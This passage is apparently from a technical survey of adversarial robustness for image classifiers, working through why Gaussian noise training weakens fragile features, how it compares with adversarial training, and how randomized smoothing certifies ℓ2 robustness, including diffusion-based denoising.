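Treating non-robust features as high-frequency features is a shortcut that works best for ordinary convolutional networks on CIFAR-10, where fine detail is useful, faint and easy to reverse. It works poorly for models trained on ImageNet, vision transformers and adversarially trained networks, all of which can be vulnerable at low or middle frequencies. The evidence does not support treating the two as identical in any of these cases.

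Pooling affects fine and smooth changes differently, even in the row of eight pixels. Averaging neighbouring pairs turns 59 and 61 into 60, and 19 and 21 into 20. If an attacker reverses the fine pattern, the averages stay the same, so this attack fails. But if the attacker adds 2 to every pixel in the left half and subtracts 2 from every pixel in the right half, the averages become 62 and 18. This smooth change keeps its full size after averaging, although it is no larger at any pixel than the fine change that averaging removed.

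## Why training with Gaussian noise weakens non-robust features

Averaging neighbouring pixels removes only perturbations that vary quickly across the image. Gaussian noise, by contrast, is equally strong at every spatial frequency, so its effect on a linear feature depends only on the feature's fragility r, whether the feature is a coarse shape or a fine texture. An attacker with an ℓ2 budget exploits the same fragility, so training on noisy images reduces the weight of the features that such an attacker would use.

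### What noise does to a linear feature

Take a linear feature f(x) = a·x/s, where a is the list of weights and s is the standard deviation of a·x over the data. Add noise ν to the image, with an independent value of standard deviation σ for every pixel:

f(x + ν) = f(x) + (a·ν)/s.

The variances of independent random values add up, so a·ν has variance σ²(a₁² + a₂² + …) = σ²‖a‖². Dividing by s divides this by s². The noise therefore adds

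σ²‖a‖²/s² = σ²r²

to the variance of the feature. An attacker with budget ε lowers y·f by εr on every image, while noise scatters it at random with a standard deviation of σr.

The noise has mean zero and is unrelated to the label, so the average of y·f is still ρ. But the feature's variance has risen from 1 to 1 + σ²r², which makes it a less reliable guide to the label. Least squares training on noisy images looks for the weight w that minimises

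E[ (y − w·f(x + ν))² ] = 1 − 2wρ + w²(1 + σ²r²).

Setting the derivative to zero gives

w = ρ / (1 + σ²r²).

Without noise, the weight is ρ and does not depend on fragility. Noise halves the weight when σ = 1/r. If the weights a have length 1, 1/r is the standard deviation of the images in the direction of a. Noise with σ = 0.25 therefore removes half the weight of a direction if the standard deviation is 0.25, about 96% if it is 0.05, and about 0.2% if it is 5. Photographs vary least at high frequencies, which is why the Fourier sensitivity maps of noise-trained networks show the largest gains there.

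Zero-mean noise does not change a weighted sum on average, as Goodfellow and colleagues argued, but the squared error also depends on the variance.

### The two-feature example with noise

The earlier worked example had a robust feature f₁, with usefulness 0.8 and fragility 0.2, and a fragile feature f₂, with usefulness 0.5 and fragility 4. Their weights are perpendicular, so the noise in one is independent of the noise in the other, and the formula applies to each separately. For σ = 0.5,

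w₁ = 0.8 / (1 + 0.25·0.04) = 0.8/1.01 ≈ 0.79,

w₂ = 0.5 / (1 + 0.25·16) = 0.5/5 = 0.10.

Noise training leaves the robust feature almost unchanged and removes four fifths of the weight of the fragile one. The mean margin on clean images is 0.8·0.79 + 0.5·0.10 ≈ 0.68, down from 0.89. Per unit of change in the image, an attacker can now move the total by

√( (0.79·0.2)² + (0.10·4)² ) ≈ 0.43,

compared with 2.006 before. An attack with ε = 0.5 lowers the mean margin by 0.215, to about 0.47. After ordinary training, the same attack reduced it to −0.11.

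Other noise levels give the following results, again assuming normally distributed margins to obtain the accuracies:

| Training noise σ | Weight of f₁ | Weight of f₂ | Mean margin, clean | Mean margin, attacked | Accuracy, clean | Accuracy, attacked |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.80 | 0.50 | 0.89 | −0.11 | 99.8% | 36% |
| 0.1 | 0.80 | 0.43 | 0.86 | −0.01 | 99.7% | 49% |
| 0.25 | 0.80 | 0.25 | 0.76 | 0.26 | 98.7% | 77% |
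| 0.5 | 0.79 | 0.10 | 0.68 | 0.47 | 95% | 87% |
| 1 | 0.77 | 0.03 | 0.63 | 0.53 | 92% | 89% |

The first increases in noise lower clean accuracy only slightly and add a lot of robustness. Beyond σ = 0.5, f₂ has almost no weight, so more noise adds little robustness while clean accuracy keeps falling. Training with noise and adversarial training both lower clean accuracy because they reduce the weight on f₂, which contains real information about the label.

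### Noise as a penalty on steep functions

The same result can be written as a penalty. For a linear classifier that computes v·x,

E[ (y − v·x − v·ν)² ] = E[ (y − v·x)² ] + σ²‖v‖².

Training on noisy images is thus the same as training on clean images with a penalty on the squared weights, which statisticians call ridge regression. An ℓ2 attack changes the output by ε‖v‖, so shrinking the weights with this penalty also reduces the attack's effect.

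Bishop (1995), in *Training with Noise is Equivalent to Tikhonov Regularization*, extended this to neural networks. Let F(x) be the network's output. For small noise, F(x + ν) is approximately F(x) plus a term in the slopes of F and a term in its second derivatives. Averaging the squared error over the noise leaves two extra terms. One contains the squared slopes. The other contains the second derivatives multiplied by the network's error. At the optimum, the output for each input is close to the average of the correct answers for that input, so the errors average out and the term with the second derivatives disappears, to the order of σ². What remains is

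E[ (y − F(x))² ] + σ² · E[ ‖∇F(x)‖² ],

where ∇F(x) is the gradient of the output with respect to the pixels. A small ℓ2 attack changes the output by about ε‖∇F(x)‖, so the argument for linear classifiers carries over to networks as long as the noise is small.

Classifiers usually minimise the cross-entropy loss, which compares predicted probabilities with the correct labels, instead of the squared error. Bishop also derived the noise penalty for this loss. If p is the predicted probability of a class and z is the score from which the network computes p, the penalty is proportional to p(1 − p) times the squared slope of z. The factor p(1 − p) is 0.25 when p is 0.5 and about 0.01 when p is 0.99. For the same slope, an image classified with 99% confidence therefore adds only about 4% as much penalty as one classified with 50% confidence. As a result, training with noise flattens the score mainly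 near the decision boundary.

A few years earlier, Reed, Marks and Oh (1992), in *An Equivalence between Sigmoidal Gain Scaling and Training with Noisy (Jittered) Input*, had described the effect as smoothing. A network trained with noise learns a blurred version of the function it would otherwise learn, in which each value is an average over nearby inputs. They also pointed out that training with noise has to present many more samples to average out the noise.

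Adversarial training gives a related but different penalty. In the linear case, the attacker turns an error of size |e| into |e| + ε‖v‖. The squared error becomes

e² + 2ε|e|·‖v‖ + ε²‖v‖².

When σ = ε, noise training has the last term but not the middle one. Noise reduces the error as often as it increases it, so the middle term averages to zero, whereas an attacker always increases the error. Adversarial training therefore penalizes fragile features more heavily than noise training does at this noise level, especially on images the classifier already gets wrong.

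### Noise and adversarial training on two normal distributions

Ilyas and colleagues expected noise to affect non-robust features disproportionately. Their model with two normally distributed classes allows a direct comparison between training with noise and adversarial training. The classes have means +μ and −μ and share a covariance matrix Σ, which records how much the images vary in each direction. The most likely class for an image x is the sign of xᵀΣ⁻¹μ. The classifier's weight along any principal direction of the data is therefore the mean along that direction divided by the variance, so a direction with a tiny variance can have a very large weight.

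Under an ℓ2 attack, training still finds the true mean, but it replaces Σ with

Σᵣ = ½Σ + (1/λ)I + √( (1/λ)Σ + ¼Σ² ),

where I is the identity matrix, which has the same variance in every direction, and λ falls as the budget ε rises. Ilyas and colleagues proved this for small budgets and a slightly simplified attacker, who must apply one linear rule to all images. The simplification matters less and less as the number of dimensions grows.

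For noise training, the corresponding result takes one line. Adding independent noise to normally distributed data gives normally distributed data with the same means and covariance

Σ + σ²I.

Both methods thus add roughly a multiple of the identity to the covariance matrix. Gaussian noise adds σ² to the variance in every direction. Adversarial training adds about 1/λ in directions where the data vary little and up to 2/λ where they vary a lot.

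Suppose one direction has a variance of 4 and a mean of 2, and another has a variance of 0.01 and a mean of 0.1. In both, the mean is one standard deviation from zero, so they are equally useful. To put the methods on the same scale, let σ² and 1/λ both be 0.25:

| Training | Learned variance, high | Learned variance, low | Weight, high | Weight, low | Accuracy, clean | Accuracy, ε = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
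| Ordinary | 4 | 0.01 | 0.50 | 10 | 92% | 2% |
| Noise | 4.25 | 0.26 | 0.47 | 0.38 | 85% | 76% |
| Adversarial | 4.49 | 0.31 | 0.45 | 0.33 | 85% | 77% |

Either method cuts the weight of the low-variance direction by more than 95% and hardly changes the weight of the other direction. In this model, noise training is a good substitute for adversarial training against an ℓ2 attack.

### Why random noise is much weaker than an attack

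Noise training works in these examples even though random noise is a very poor attack. The noise has a standard deviation of σ along any single direction, but its total length is about σ√d, where d is the number of pixel values. For σ = 0.1 on a CIFAR-10 image, the total length is about 0.1·√3072 ≈ 5.54, of which typically about 0.1 lies along the direction an attacker would choose. The rest moves the image parallel to a linear classifier's decision boundary and doesn't affect its output.

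*Analysis of classifiers' robustness to adversarial perturbations* (2015) related the two kinds of robustness for linear classifiers. Fawzi, Moosavi-Dezfooli and Frossard (2016), in *Robustness of classifiers*, extended the relation to nonlinear ones and to a mixture of the two. In the mixed case, the attacker receives m random directions and may combine them in the most harmful way. On average, these directions contain a fraction m/d of the squared length of the best attack. The shortest successful perturbation is therefore longer than the unrestricted one by a factor of about

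√(d/m).

With a single random direction, the factor is √d, which is about 55 for CIFAR-10 and about 400 for the ImageNet networks that Fawzi and colleagues tested. It falls quickly as m grows. An attacker who controls only a random 1% of the dimensions needs a perturbation 10 times as long as the shortest one possible with full control. In one demonstration, an imperceptible perturbation made only of moved and resized copies of the words "NIPS", "SPAIN" and "2016" caused a network to classify an image as "pineapple".

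The proof applies to a deep network only if the boundary between two classes is nearly flat. Fawzi and colleagues measured flatness by the radius of the largest ball that touches the boundary without crossing it. This radius must be at least about 5·d/m times the distance from the image to the boundary, or about 500 times that distance when m = d/100.

They tested the formula on LeNet, a small early network, using handwritten digits and CIFAR-10, and on two VGG networks using ImageNet. The average length of the shortest perturbation was within 10% of the prediction from m = d down to m = d/100. This is good evidence for the mixed case, but the evidence for pure noise is weaker because the flatness condition is far stricter and curvature is hard to measure in so many dimensions. Two-dimensional slices through the boundaries looked nearly flat except where several classes meet. An estimate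 from one such slice met the condition down to about m = d/1000, which is still far from a single random direction.

The factor √d also explains why noise training needs noise that looks much stronger than the attack. In the penalty σ²‖v‖², the σ that corresponds to a budget ε is roughly ε, and noise at that level is √d times as long as the attack. Goodfellow and colleagues ran a control experiment in which the noise changed each pixel by at most as much as the attack did, and it hardly improved resistance to attack. On a digit with 784 pixels, such noise typically moves a weighted sum by at most 1/28 as much as the attack does, if the weights have equal magnitude. To move the sum as much as the attack does, the noise would have to be so strong that it hid the digit.

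### From errors in noise to distance from the boundary

If the boundary is flat, an image's error rate in noise determines its distance from the boundary. Let d₀ be the shortest distance from the clean image to the boundary. Only the noise along the perpendicular direction matters, and its standard deviation is σ. The classifier makes an error when this part of the noise exceeds d₀, so

error rate = Φ(−d₀/σ),

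where Φ(t) is the probability that a standard normal value is below t. Ford and colleagues used this relation to argue that adversarial examples are no closer than one should expect. Suppose a classifier makes 1% errors on noisy copies of a CIFAR-10 image with σ = 0.1. Since Φ(−2.33) ≈ 0.01, the boundary is at a distance of about 0.23. The noisy copies are about 5.54 away, more than 20 times as far.

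To test this on deep networks, Ford and colleagues found, for each test image, the σ at which the network misclassified 1% of the noisy copies. They then used PGD to search for the nearest error. They tested ordinary and noise-trained networks on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, and an adversarially trained one on CIFAR-10. Most images lay close to the line the formula predicts. The adversarially trained network deviated most, and its nearest errors were further away than its error rate in noise implied.

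For an individual image, the noise error rate for one wrong class can roughly predict the distance to that class without predicting the distance to the nearest error of any kind. An ImageNet network classified 0.1% of noisy copies of one panda photograph as a miniature poodle at σ = 0.08. If the boundary were flat, the nearest "poodle" would be at a distance of 0.246, and the attack found one at 0.189. But an attack allowed any wrong class found "indri", a kind of lemur, at only 0.024.

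A related result holds for boundaries of any shape, but it concerns noisy images instead of clean ones. If a network misclassifies a share q of the noisy copies of an image, with q below one half, then at least half of the copies lie within −σΦ⁻¹(q) of an error. Here Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of Φ, and Φ⁻¹(q) is negative, so the distance is positive. This result follows from the Gaussian isoperimetric inequality, and the bound is exact only for a flat boundary. At σ = 0.6, the typical noisy image can be 5 units from the nearest error only if the network misclassifies fewer than one copy in 10¹⁵.

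Ford and colleagues found that five networks were already close to this limit. Changing the shape of their boundaries could therefore do little to make noisy images safer from attack, so the networks would have to make fewer errors on those images. Under the theorem, a low error rate in noise permits robustness but does not guarantee it.

### Noise training and adversarial training on deep networks

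Ford and colleagues found that noise training helps against attacks and adversarial training helps against noise, as expected if fragility links the two problems. Both methods increased the amount of noise a classifier could withstand on CIFAR-10 images and the distance to the nearest error that PGD could find. Noise training gave the larger increase in noise tolerance, while adversarial training gave the larger increase in distance. Noise training moderately improved robustness to standard attacks, though less than adversarial training did. The earlier figures for shot noise also show that adversarial training helps with noise, even though the network never sees random noise during training.

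Training with too much noise can make a classifier less accurate on corrupted images than training with none. Ford and colleagues measured average accuracy over a set of corruptions that excluded Gaussian noise. It was 76.3% with ordinary training, 80.9% with adversarial training and 81.2% with noise of up to σ = 0.1, but 74.7% with noise of up to σ = 0.4.

Tests with Gaussian noise also exposed several defences that had only appeared to work, including JPEG compression, reducing the number of colour levels, and randomly resizing the image. These defences made gradients useless to an attacker without moving the errors further from the images. None of them improved accuracy in Gaussian noise on ImageNet. A defence that moves a nearly flat boundary away from the images should also reduce errors in noise, so the absence of any gain is a warning sign, and accuracy in noise is much easier to measure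 than resistance to every possible attack.

### The cost in accuracy

Noise training lowers clean accuracy by an amount that depends on the dataset. Ford and colleagues trained ImageNet networks with different amounts of noise and tested each on clean images and on images with its own level of noise:

| Noise σ | Clean test images | Noisy test images |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 75.9% | – |
| 0.1 | 75.5% | 73.9% |
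| 0.2 | 75.2% | 70.9% |
| 0.4 | 74.2% | 65.2% |
| 0.8 | 72.4% | 54.0% |

Training with even very strong noise lowers accuracy on clean ImageNet images by only 3.5 points. Noise is a much bigger problem for CIFAR-10 networks, whose accuracy on noisy test images was 77.5% at σ = 0.15 and 62.2% at σ = 0.25. Image size probably explains much of the difference. If a pattern covers four times as many pixels with the same contrast, the data vary twice as much along its direction, which halves its fragility. A dog's outline covers far more pixels in an ImageNet image than in a CIFAR-10 image, so noise hides it less.

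Errors on noisy images limit how much noise training can use. Matching an ℓ2 budget of 0.5 on CIFAR-10 requires σ of about 0.5, but at about 0.25 the network already misclassifies more than a third of the noisy images.

Lopes, Yin and colleagues (2019), in *Improving Robustness Without Sacrificing Accuracy with Patch Gaussian Augmentation*, tried to avoid the loss of accuracy by adding noise only to a randomly placed square in each training image. On CIFAR-10, whose images are 32 pixels wide, they used squares about 25 pixels wide and noise of up to σ = 1.

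| Training | CIFAR-10, clean | ImageNet (ResNet-50), clean | CIFAR-10, relative corruption error | The same, without noise corruptions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 96.2% | 76.4% | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Noise everywhere | 94.1% | 75.6% | 0.89 | 1.00 |
| Noise in a patch | 96.6% | 76.0% | 0.80 | 0.86 |

The last two columns give the average error on corrupted images relative to the ordinary network. Whole-image noise hardly helped with corruptions other than noise, but patch noise did help. Patch noise also raised clean accuracy slightly on CIFAR-10, and on ImageNet with ResNet-50 it recovered half of the clean accuracy lost with whole-image noise. The larger ResNet-200 lost no clean accuracy with either method. In object detection, where the network must also locate the objects, a standard precision score fell from 33.2 to 29.3 with whole-image noise and rose to 34.2 with patch noise.

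The way Lopes and colleagues chose the settings slightly favours patch noise in this comparison. For each method, they looked for the setting most robust to noise among those with at least 96.5% clean accuracy, the minimum for this CIFAR-10 network. No setting with noise everywhere reached that minimum, so for that method they reported the setting with the best clean accuracy. The table therefore shows a real difference on clean images, but it does not compare the methods at equal strength.

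The linear argument cannot explain the advantage of patch noise. A linear classifier has the same weights for every image, whether or not a given pixel is noisy. If the patch covers a pixel in a fraction c of the training images, the noise adds cσ² to that pixel's variance on average, which is the same as weaker noise everywhere. But a deep network can use fine detail where the image is clean and ignore it where it is noisy. Lopes and colleagues found signs of this. The early layers discarded high frequencies when the network was trained with noise everywhere but kept them when it was trained with patch noise, and the patch-trained network classified high-pass filtered images about as well as an ordinary network did.

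Relying on fine detail in clean images helps accuracy but may make a network less secure. An adversarial example has no visible noise, so the network may also rely on fine detail that an attacker has changed. The experiments measured robustness to common corruptions, not attacks, so they do not establish whether patch noise weakens non-robust features.

### Where the linear argument stops

The derivation assumes an ℓ2 attacker. Under an ℓ∞ budget, an attack's effect depends on the sum of the absolute weights instead of ‖a‖, so noise training can favour the less robust features. In the artificial dataset of Tsipras and colleagues, for example, an ℓ∞ attacker can reverse the average of the 10,000 weak coordinates but not the single strong one.

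In the ℓ2 norm, by contrast, the strong coordinate is more fragile than the average. Its fragility is 1, while the average's is about 0.32 because independent noise in 10,000 coordinates mostly cancels. Without noise, least squares gives the standardized average a weight of 0.67 and the strong coordinate 0.33. Training with Gaussian noise of σ = 1 changes these weights to 0.77 and 0.12, so the classifier relies even more on the average, which an ℓ∞ attacker can reverse.

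The mismatch also occurs in a trained network. Mądry and colleagues adversarially trained a network on handwritten digits, and it resists small ℓ∞ attacks. But Ford and colleagues found that it was less accurate than an ordinary network on images with Gaussian noise. At σ = 0.3, its accuracy was 78.2%, compared with 96.9% for the ordinary network. When random pixels were turned black, its accuracy was 27.5%, compared with 81.4% for the ordinary network.

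This seems to happen because the network learned to apply a threshold to each pixel, which turns greys into black or white. If the threshold is 0.5, an attacker who can add at most 0.3 to each pixel cannot turn a black pixel white. But Gaussian noise with σ = 0.3 exceeds 0.5 about 5% of the time, so it turns dozens of black pixels white in each image. Because a threshold is sharply nonlinear, the slope at the clean image does not predict the effect of larger changes.

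The formulas also use averages over all possible images, but a deep network trains on a limited number and can memorise them. At σ = 0.15, Ford and colleagues' CIFAR-10 network correctly classified 99.9% of noisy training images but only 77.5% of noisy test images, even though each training image had fresh noise every time it was used. This difference shows that noise training had not simply taught the network to ignore fragile features.

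A deep network can also adapt to the exact kind of noise it is trained on. An ImageNet network trained with Gaussian noise was 57% accurate on images with the most severe Gaussian noise in a standard test. Its accuracy fell to 10% when Ford and colleagues tested it on JPEG-compressed versions of the same noisy images, which people can hardly tell from the originals. Compression changed the images much less than the noise did, so it should have little effect on a linear classifier that had learned to give fragile features little weight. The network must instead have relied on some property of uncompressed noise.

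Finally, most noisy training images are far from the region an attacker searches. With σ = 0.1, they lie about 5.5 units from the original CIFAR-10 image, while the usual ℓ2 budget is 0.5. Good performance at 5.5 units implies good performance at 0.5 only if the decision boundary has a simple shape in between. An attacker could easily reach a small pocket of errors 0.3 units from the clean image, but random noise would almost never land in it, so the training loss would barely penalize it. The network could then classify nearly every noisy copy correctly and still fail on an adversarial example. Voting over noisy copies avoids this problem because the vote does not depend on the network's prediction at any single point.

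## Randomized smoothing: voting over noisy copies of an image

Randomized smoothing classifies many noisy copies of an image and returns the most common answer. An attacker gains little by moving the image into a small region that the classifier gets wrong, because nearly all the noisy copies fall outside that region. The method also provides a certificate, a proof that no change below a certain ℓ2 norm can alter the answer.

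Other researchers had already proved guarantees of this kind, but with smaller radii than necessary. Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019), in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*, found the largest radius that the votes alone can justify.

### How the vote and the certificate work

The method starts from an ordinary network f, called the base classifier. The smoothed classifier g returns the class that f is most likely to return when Gaussian noise ν is added to the image:

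g(x) = the class c with the highest probability P( f(x + ν) = c ).

Nobody can calculate these probabilities exactly for a neural network, so the program estimates them by sampling. Cohen and colleagues' procedure for a photograph of a truck is as follows.

1. Train the base classifier on images with Gaussian noise of standard deviation σ.
2. Add noise with the same σ to 100 copies of the photograph, classify them, and note the most common label, say "truck".
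3. Classify 100,000 fresh noisy copies and count how many the network labels "truck".
4. Use the count to calculate a lower bound p on the true probability of "truck". The bound allows for bad luck in the sampling and is too high in at most one run in 1,000.
5. If p is above one half, return "truck" with the certified radius R = σΦ⁻¹(p). Otherwise, abstain.

The third step needs fresh noisy copies because the label that won the first vote may have won partly by luck, which would inflate its share of that vote.

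With σ = 0.5 and p = 0.9, Φ⁻¹(p) is about 1.28, so the radius is about 0.64. The radius is about 0.13 for p = 0.6 and 1.16 for p = 0.99. The noise is much larger than any of these radii, since a typical noisy copy of a CIFAR-10 image at this σ is about 28 units from the original.

The formula treats all the votes for other classes as if they went to a single runner-up. If the runner-up's probability is at most q, the full result is R = (σ/2)·(Φ⁻¹(p) − Φ⁻¹(q)), and setting q = 1 − p gives the simpler formula. Cohen and colleagues found that this simplification usually reduces the radius only slightly, because most of the remaining votes go to one class.

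A certificate guarantees that the answer is stable, but the answer can still be wrong. Researchers therefore report certified accuracy at a radius r, the share of test images that the smoothed classifier labels correctly with a certified radius of at least r.

Certifying one image took 15 seconds on CIFAR-10 and 110 seconds on ImageNet with a 2018 graphics card. Predicting a label without a radius is much faster, taking 0.15 seconds per ImageNet image with 100 copies. With that many copies, the classifier abstained on 12% of images, most of which the full vote would have got wrong. With 10,000 copies, it abstained on 1%.

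An attacker can also make the program abstain. A change slightly smaller than the certified radius may leave the correct class with just over half the votes, which is too close for the program to name a winner. The certificate rules out a wrong answer in this case, but not an abstention.

### Why the guarantee holds

Suppose an attacker changes the image from x to x + δ. The cloud of noisy copies then shifts by δ but keeps its shape. The old and new clouds overlap, so a network that labels most of the old cloud "truck" must also label part of the new one "truck". The proof finds the smallest possible size of that part.

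We know only that the network's "truck" region contains at least a share p of the first cloud. The worst region contains exactly that share and as little of the second cloud as possible. We can construct it by adding points in order, starting with those least likely in the second cloud relative to the first. For two Gaussian clouds of the same width, this relative likelihood depends only on how far a point lies in the direction of δ, so the worst region ends at a flat boundary perpendicular to δ. This argument is the Neyman–Pearson lemma.

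The flat boundary must be at a distance of σΦ⁻¹(p) from x for the region to contain a share p of the first cloud. Moving the image towards the boundary by ‖δ‖ reduces the share to

Φ( Φ⁻¹(p) − ‖δ‖/σ ).

This lower bound is above one half as long as ‖δ‖ is less than σΦ⁻¹(p), which is called the certified radius. For example, with σ = 0.5 and p = 0.9, an attack of length 0.5 can reduce the share of votes for "truck" to 61% at worst, so "truck" still wins.

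Ford and colleagues used the same formula to estimate how far an image is from a network's own errors. That estimate works only if the boundary is nearly flat. For the vote, the formula gives a guaranteed radius whatever the boundary's shape, because a flat boundary is the worst case. If the boundary is flat, the certified radius equals the distance to it, apart from sampling error.

With other boundaries, the true radius can be much larger than the certified one. Cohen and colleagues give a one-dimensional example in which the base classifier returns −1 in a narrow band and +1 everywhere else. If the band contains slightly less than half of the noisy copies when the image is at its centre, the vote returns +1 for every image, so no attack can change the answer. But at the centre of the band the vote is nearly even, so the certified radius there is close to zero.

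### How the number of copies limits the radius

Even a unanimous vote does not prove that p is 1. If the true probability of "truck" is p, then n independent copies all receive that label with probability pⁿ. With an allowed failure rate of α, the lower bound after a unanimous vote is therefore α^(1/n), and the largest radius that the program can certify is

σΦ⁻¹( α^(1/n) ).

For α = 0.001, this gives the following limits:

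| Noisy copies | Largest radius | Largest radius for σ = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1.50σ | 0.75 |
| 1,000 | 2.46σ | 1.23 |
| 10,000 | 3.20σ | 1.60 |
| 100,000 | 3.81σ | 1.91 |
| 1,000,000 | 4.35σ | 2.17 |

Going from 100,000 copies to a million takes ten times as much computation and raises the maximum certified radius by only 14%. Certifying a much larger radius requires a larger σ.

The number of copies also matters when the vote is not unanimous. At σ = 0.5, 90 votes out of 100 give a lower bound of about 0.78 and a radius of 0.38. With 90,000 votes out of 100,000, the bound is 0.897 and the radius is 0.63, close to the radius of 0.64 that an exact probability of 0.9 would give.

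### What the vote does to non-robust features

Voting does not change the predictions of a two-class linear classifier. The noise raises the weighted sum as often as it lowers it, so most noisy copies fall on the same side of the boundary as the clean image. A fragile linear feature therefore keeps its influence on the vote unless training has already reduced its weight.

In the earlier example with two made-up features, the votes depend heavily on how the classifier was trained. A typical image's distance from the boundary is the mean margin divided by the most that one unit of change can lower the margin. After ordinary training, this distance is 0.89/2.006 ≈ 0.44, and the correct class gets 81% of the votes under noise of σ = 0.5. After training with noise of σ = 0.5, the distance is 0.68/0.43 ≈ 1.6, and the correct class gets 99.9% of the votes under the same noise. The whole gain comes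 from the smaller weight on the fragile feature.

A deep network can also learn features that change direction over short distances, and these do average out across the copies. Suppose a feature varies as sin(ωt), where t is the image's position along some direction. Averaging over the noise multiplies it by

e^(−ω²σ²/2).

With σ = 0.25, a feature that changes sign every 0.2 units shrinks to less than a thousandth of its strength, while one that changes sign every 2 units keeps 93%. Voting therefore suppresses features that reverse over distances shorter than σ and preserves those that are stable over longer distances.

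Smoothing also limits how quickly the vote can change as the image changes. If P is the share of votes for a class, Φ⁻¹(P) changes by at most 1/σ per unit of change in the image, however steep the base classifier is. Cohen and colleagues credit this result to later work, and their own theorem follows from it.

The vote is only useful if the base classifier can recognize noisy images. Cohen and colleagues trained it with the same σ they used for the vote. They found that certified accuracy fell when the two differed, and fell more when the training noise was too low than when it was too high. *Laplace-Bridged Randomized Smoothing for Fast Certified Robustness* (Lin, Mazumder and colleagues, 2026) shows certified accuracy falling sharply on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet when the base classifier has seen only clean images.

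### The trade-off between radius and accuracy

For a given share of votes, the certified radius is proportional to σ. To certify a radius of 0.5, the correct class needs 97.7% of the votes at σ = 0.25, 84.1% at σ = 0.5 and only 69.1% at σ = 1. But stronger noise also makes it harder for the correct class to get votes, because the noise hides any pattern that varies little compared with σ. Some of these patterns would have survived an attack of the size the user cares about, so the classifier loses useful robust features along with non-robust ones.

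Cohen and colleagues measured the trade-off on CIFAR-10 with a 110-layer network:

| Noise σ | Clean accuracy | Certified at 0.25 | Certified at 0.5 | Certified at 1.0 | Certified at 1.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.12 | 83% | 60% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| 0.25 | 77% | 61% | 42% | 0% | 0% |
| 0.5 | 66% | 55% | 43% | 22% | 8% |
| 1.0 | 47% | 41% | 34% | 22% | 14% |

The zeros occur because the limited number of copies caps the radius that can be certified. With σ = 0.25 and 100,000 copies, for instance, no image can have a certified radius above 0.95. No single σ is best at every radius, so users have to decide in advance how large an attack they want to rule out.

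On ImageNet, σ = 0.25 gave 67% clean accuracy and 49% certified accuracy at a radius of 0.5. With σ = 1, clean accuracy was 44%, and certified accuracy was 38% at a radius of 0.5 and 12% at a radius of 3.

These figures cannot show whether the smoothed classifier is more or less robust than an adversarially trained one, because the two are measured differently. The adversarially trained CIFAR-10 network of Ilyas and colleagues kept 70.9% accuracy under a PGD attack with a budget of 0.5, but a stronger attack could lower that number. The smoothed classifier's certified 43% is a minimum for every attack within the radius, and its true accuracy under attack lies somewhere above that.

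Certified radii also tend to be larger on larger images. Cohen and colleagues explain this by taking a smoothed classifier for small images and adding a step that averages each two-by-two square of pixels in a larger image. The average of four independent noise values has half the standard deviation of each one, so the larger image can have twice as much noise without changing the votes, and the certified radius doubles. However, the larger image has four times as many pixels, so changing every pixel by the same amount also produces twice the ℓ2 norm. The guarantee is therefore no stronger for a change spread over the whole image.

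### What the guarantee means for an ℓ∞ attacker

If an ℓ∞ attacker changes each of d pixel values by a, the ℓ2 norm of the change is a√d. A certified ℓ2 radius of R therefore covers ℓ∞ attacks only up to

R / √d.

For CIFAR-10, √d is about 55, so the radius of 0.64 from the example above covers changes of up to about 0.0116 per value, or 3 steps on the 0-to-255 scale. Covering the usual ℓ∞ budget of 8 steps requires an ℓ2 radius of 1.74, but Cohen and colleagues could certify only 14% of test images at a radius of 1.5.

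The problem is worse on ImageNet. An image 224 pixels wide has 150,528 values, so √d is about 388. A budget of 8 steps requires a radius of 12.2, and even a single step requires 1.52. At σ = 1, the largest radius that 100,000 copies can certify is 3.8.

The same certificate allows much larger changes per pixel when an attack alters only a few pixels. Cohen and colleagues note that a radius of 1.0 allows a change of 255 steps in one pixel, 25 steps in each of 100 pixels, or 8 steps in each of 1,000.

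No proof based on the same votes could extend the guarantee beyond R. For any change longer than R, Cohen and colleagues construct a base classifier that has the same vote shares for the original image but gives a different smoothed answer after the change. A larger ℓ∞ guarantee would need a different kind of noise or more information about the network.

### Removing the noise before classifying

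Training a network on noisy images lowers its accuracy and prevents the use of the best existing classifiers as they are. One alternative is to put a denoiser, a separate network that removes noise, in front of an ordinary classifier. The certificate still holds because the proof assumes nothing about the base classifier, so the denoiser and classifier together can serve as f. *Should We Pay This Much for Robustness?* (2026) states more generally that the certificate depends on the network only through its vote share.

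The first version of this defence, from 2020, used denoisers trained for the purpose and reached only 33% certified accuracy on ImageNet at a radius of 0.5. In *(Certified!!) Adversarial Robustness for Free!*, Carlini, Tramèr and colleagues (2022) replaced these denoisers with a diffusion model, an image generator that learns to remove Gaussian noise of many strengths. They used an existing diffusion model and classifier without further training.

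For each noisy copy, the program finds the stage of the diffusion process with the same ratio of noise to image. It rescales the copy to match that stage, runs the denoiser once, and passes the result to the classifier. The vote and the certificate work as before.

This method certified 71.1% of ImageNet test images at a radius of 0.5, compared with 57% for the best earlier method. Clean accuracy was 82.8%. The advantage disappeared at large radii, and at a radius of 3 the method certified 13.1%, compared with 23.4% for the best earlier method in Carlini and colleagues' comparison.

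They attribute this to the denoiser adding detail that wasn't in the original image when there is a lot of noise. Once noise has hidden a pattern, no later step can recover it, so a denoiser can only fill in something plausible. If it fills in features of another class, the classifier returns the wrong label.

The full diffusion process, which removes the noise over many steps and adds a little fresh noise at each one, made this worse. Its images looked more realistic but often showed a different object. Running the denoiser once gave blurry images that were mostly faithful to the original. The fresh noise seems to cause much of the problem, because a multi-step method that added none did better than a single step. With σ = 1 on CIFAR-10, this method raised one classifier's accuracy on denoised images from 35.8% to 53.8%.

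Part of the improvement over earlier methods came from better classifiers trained on more data. On CIFAR-10 at a radius of 0.5, Carlini and colleagues found that a vision transformer pretrained on a large set of other images had a certified accuracy of 63.0%, compared with 55.7% for a convolutional network trained only on CIFAR-10. But after brief additional training on denoised images, the convolutional network reached 63.8%, more than any earlier method in their comparison that used no extra data, so the diffusion model also accounts for some of the improvement.

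The method still requires a lot of computation. On CIFAR-10, the denoiser and the transformer together processed 825 images per second on an A100, a data-centre graphics card. At that speed, classifying 100,000 noisy copies of one image takes about two minutes.

### Certified results since 2023

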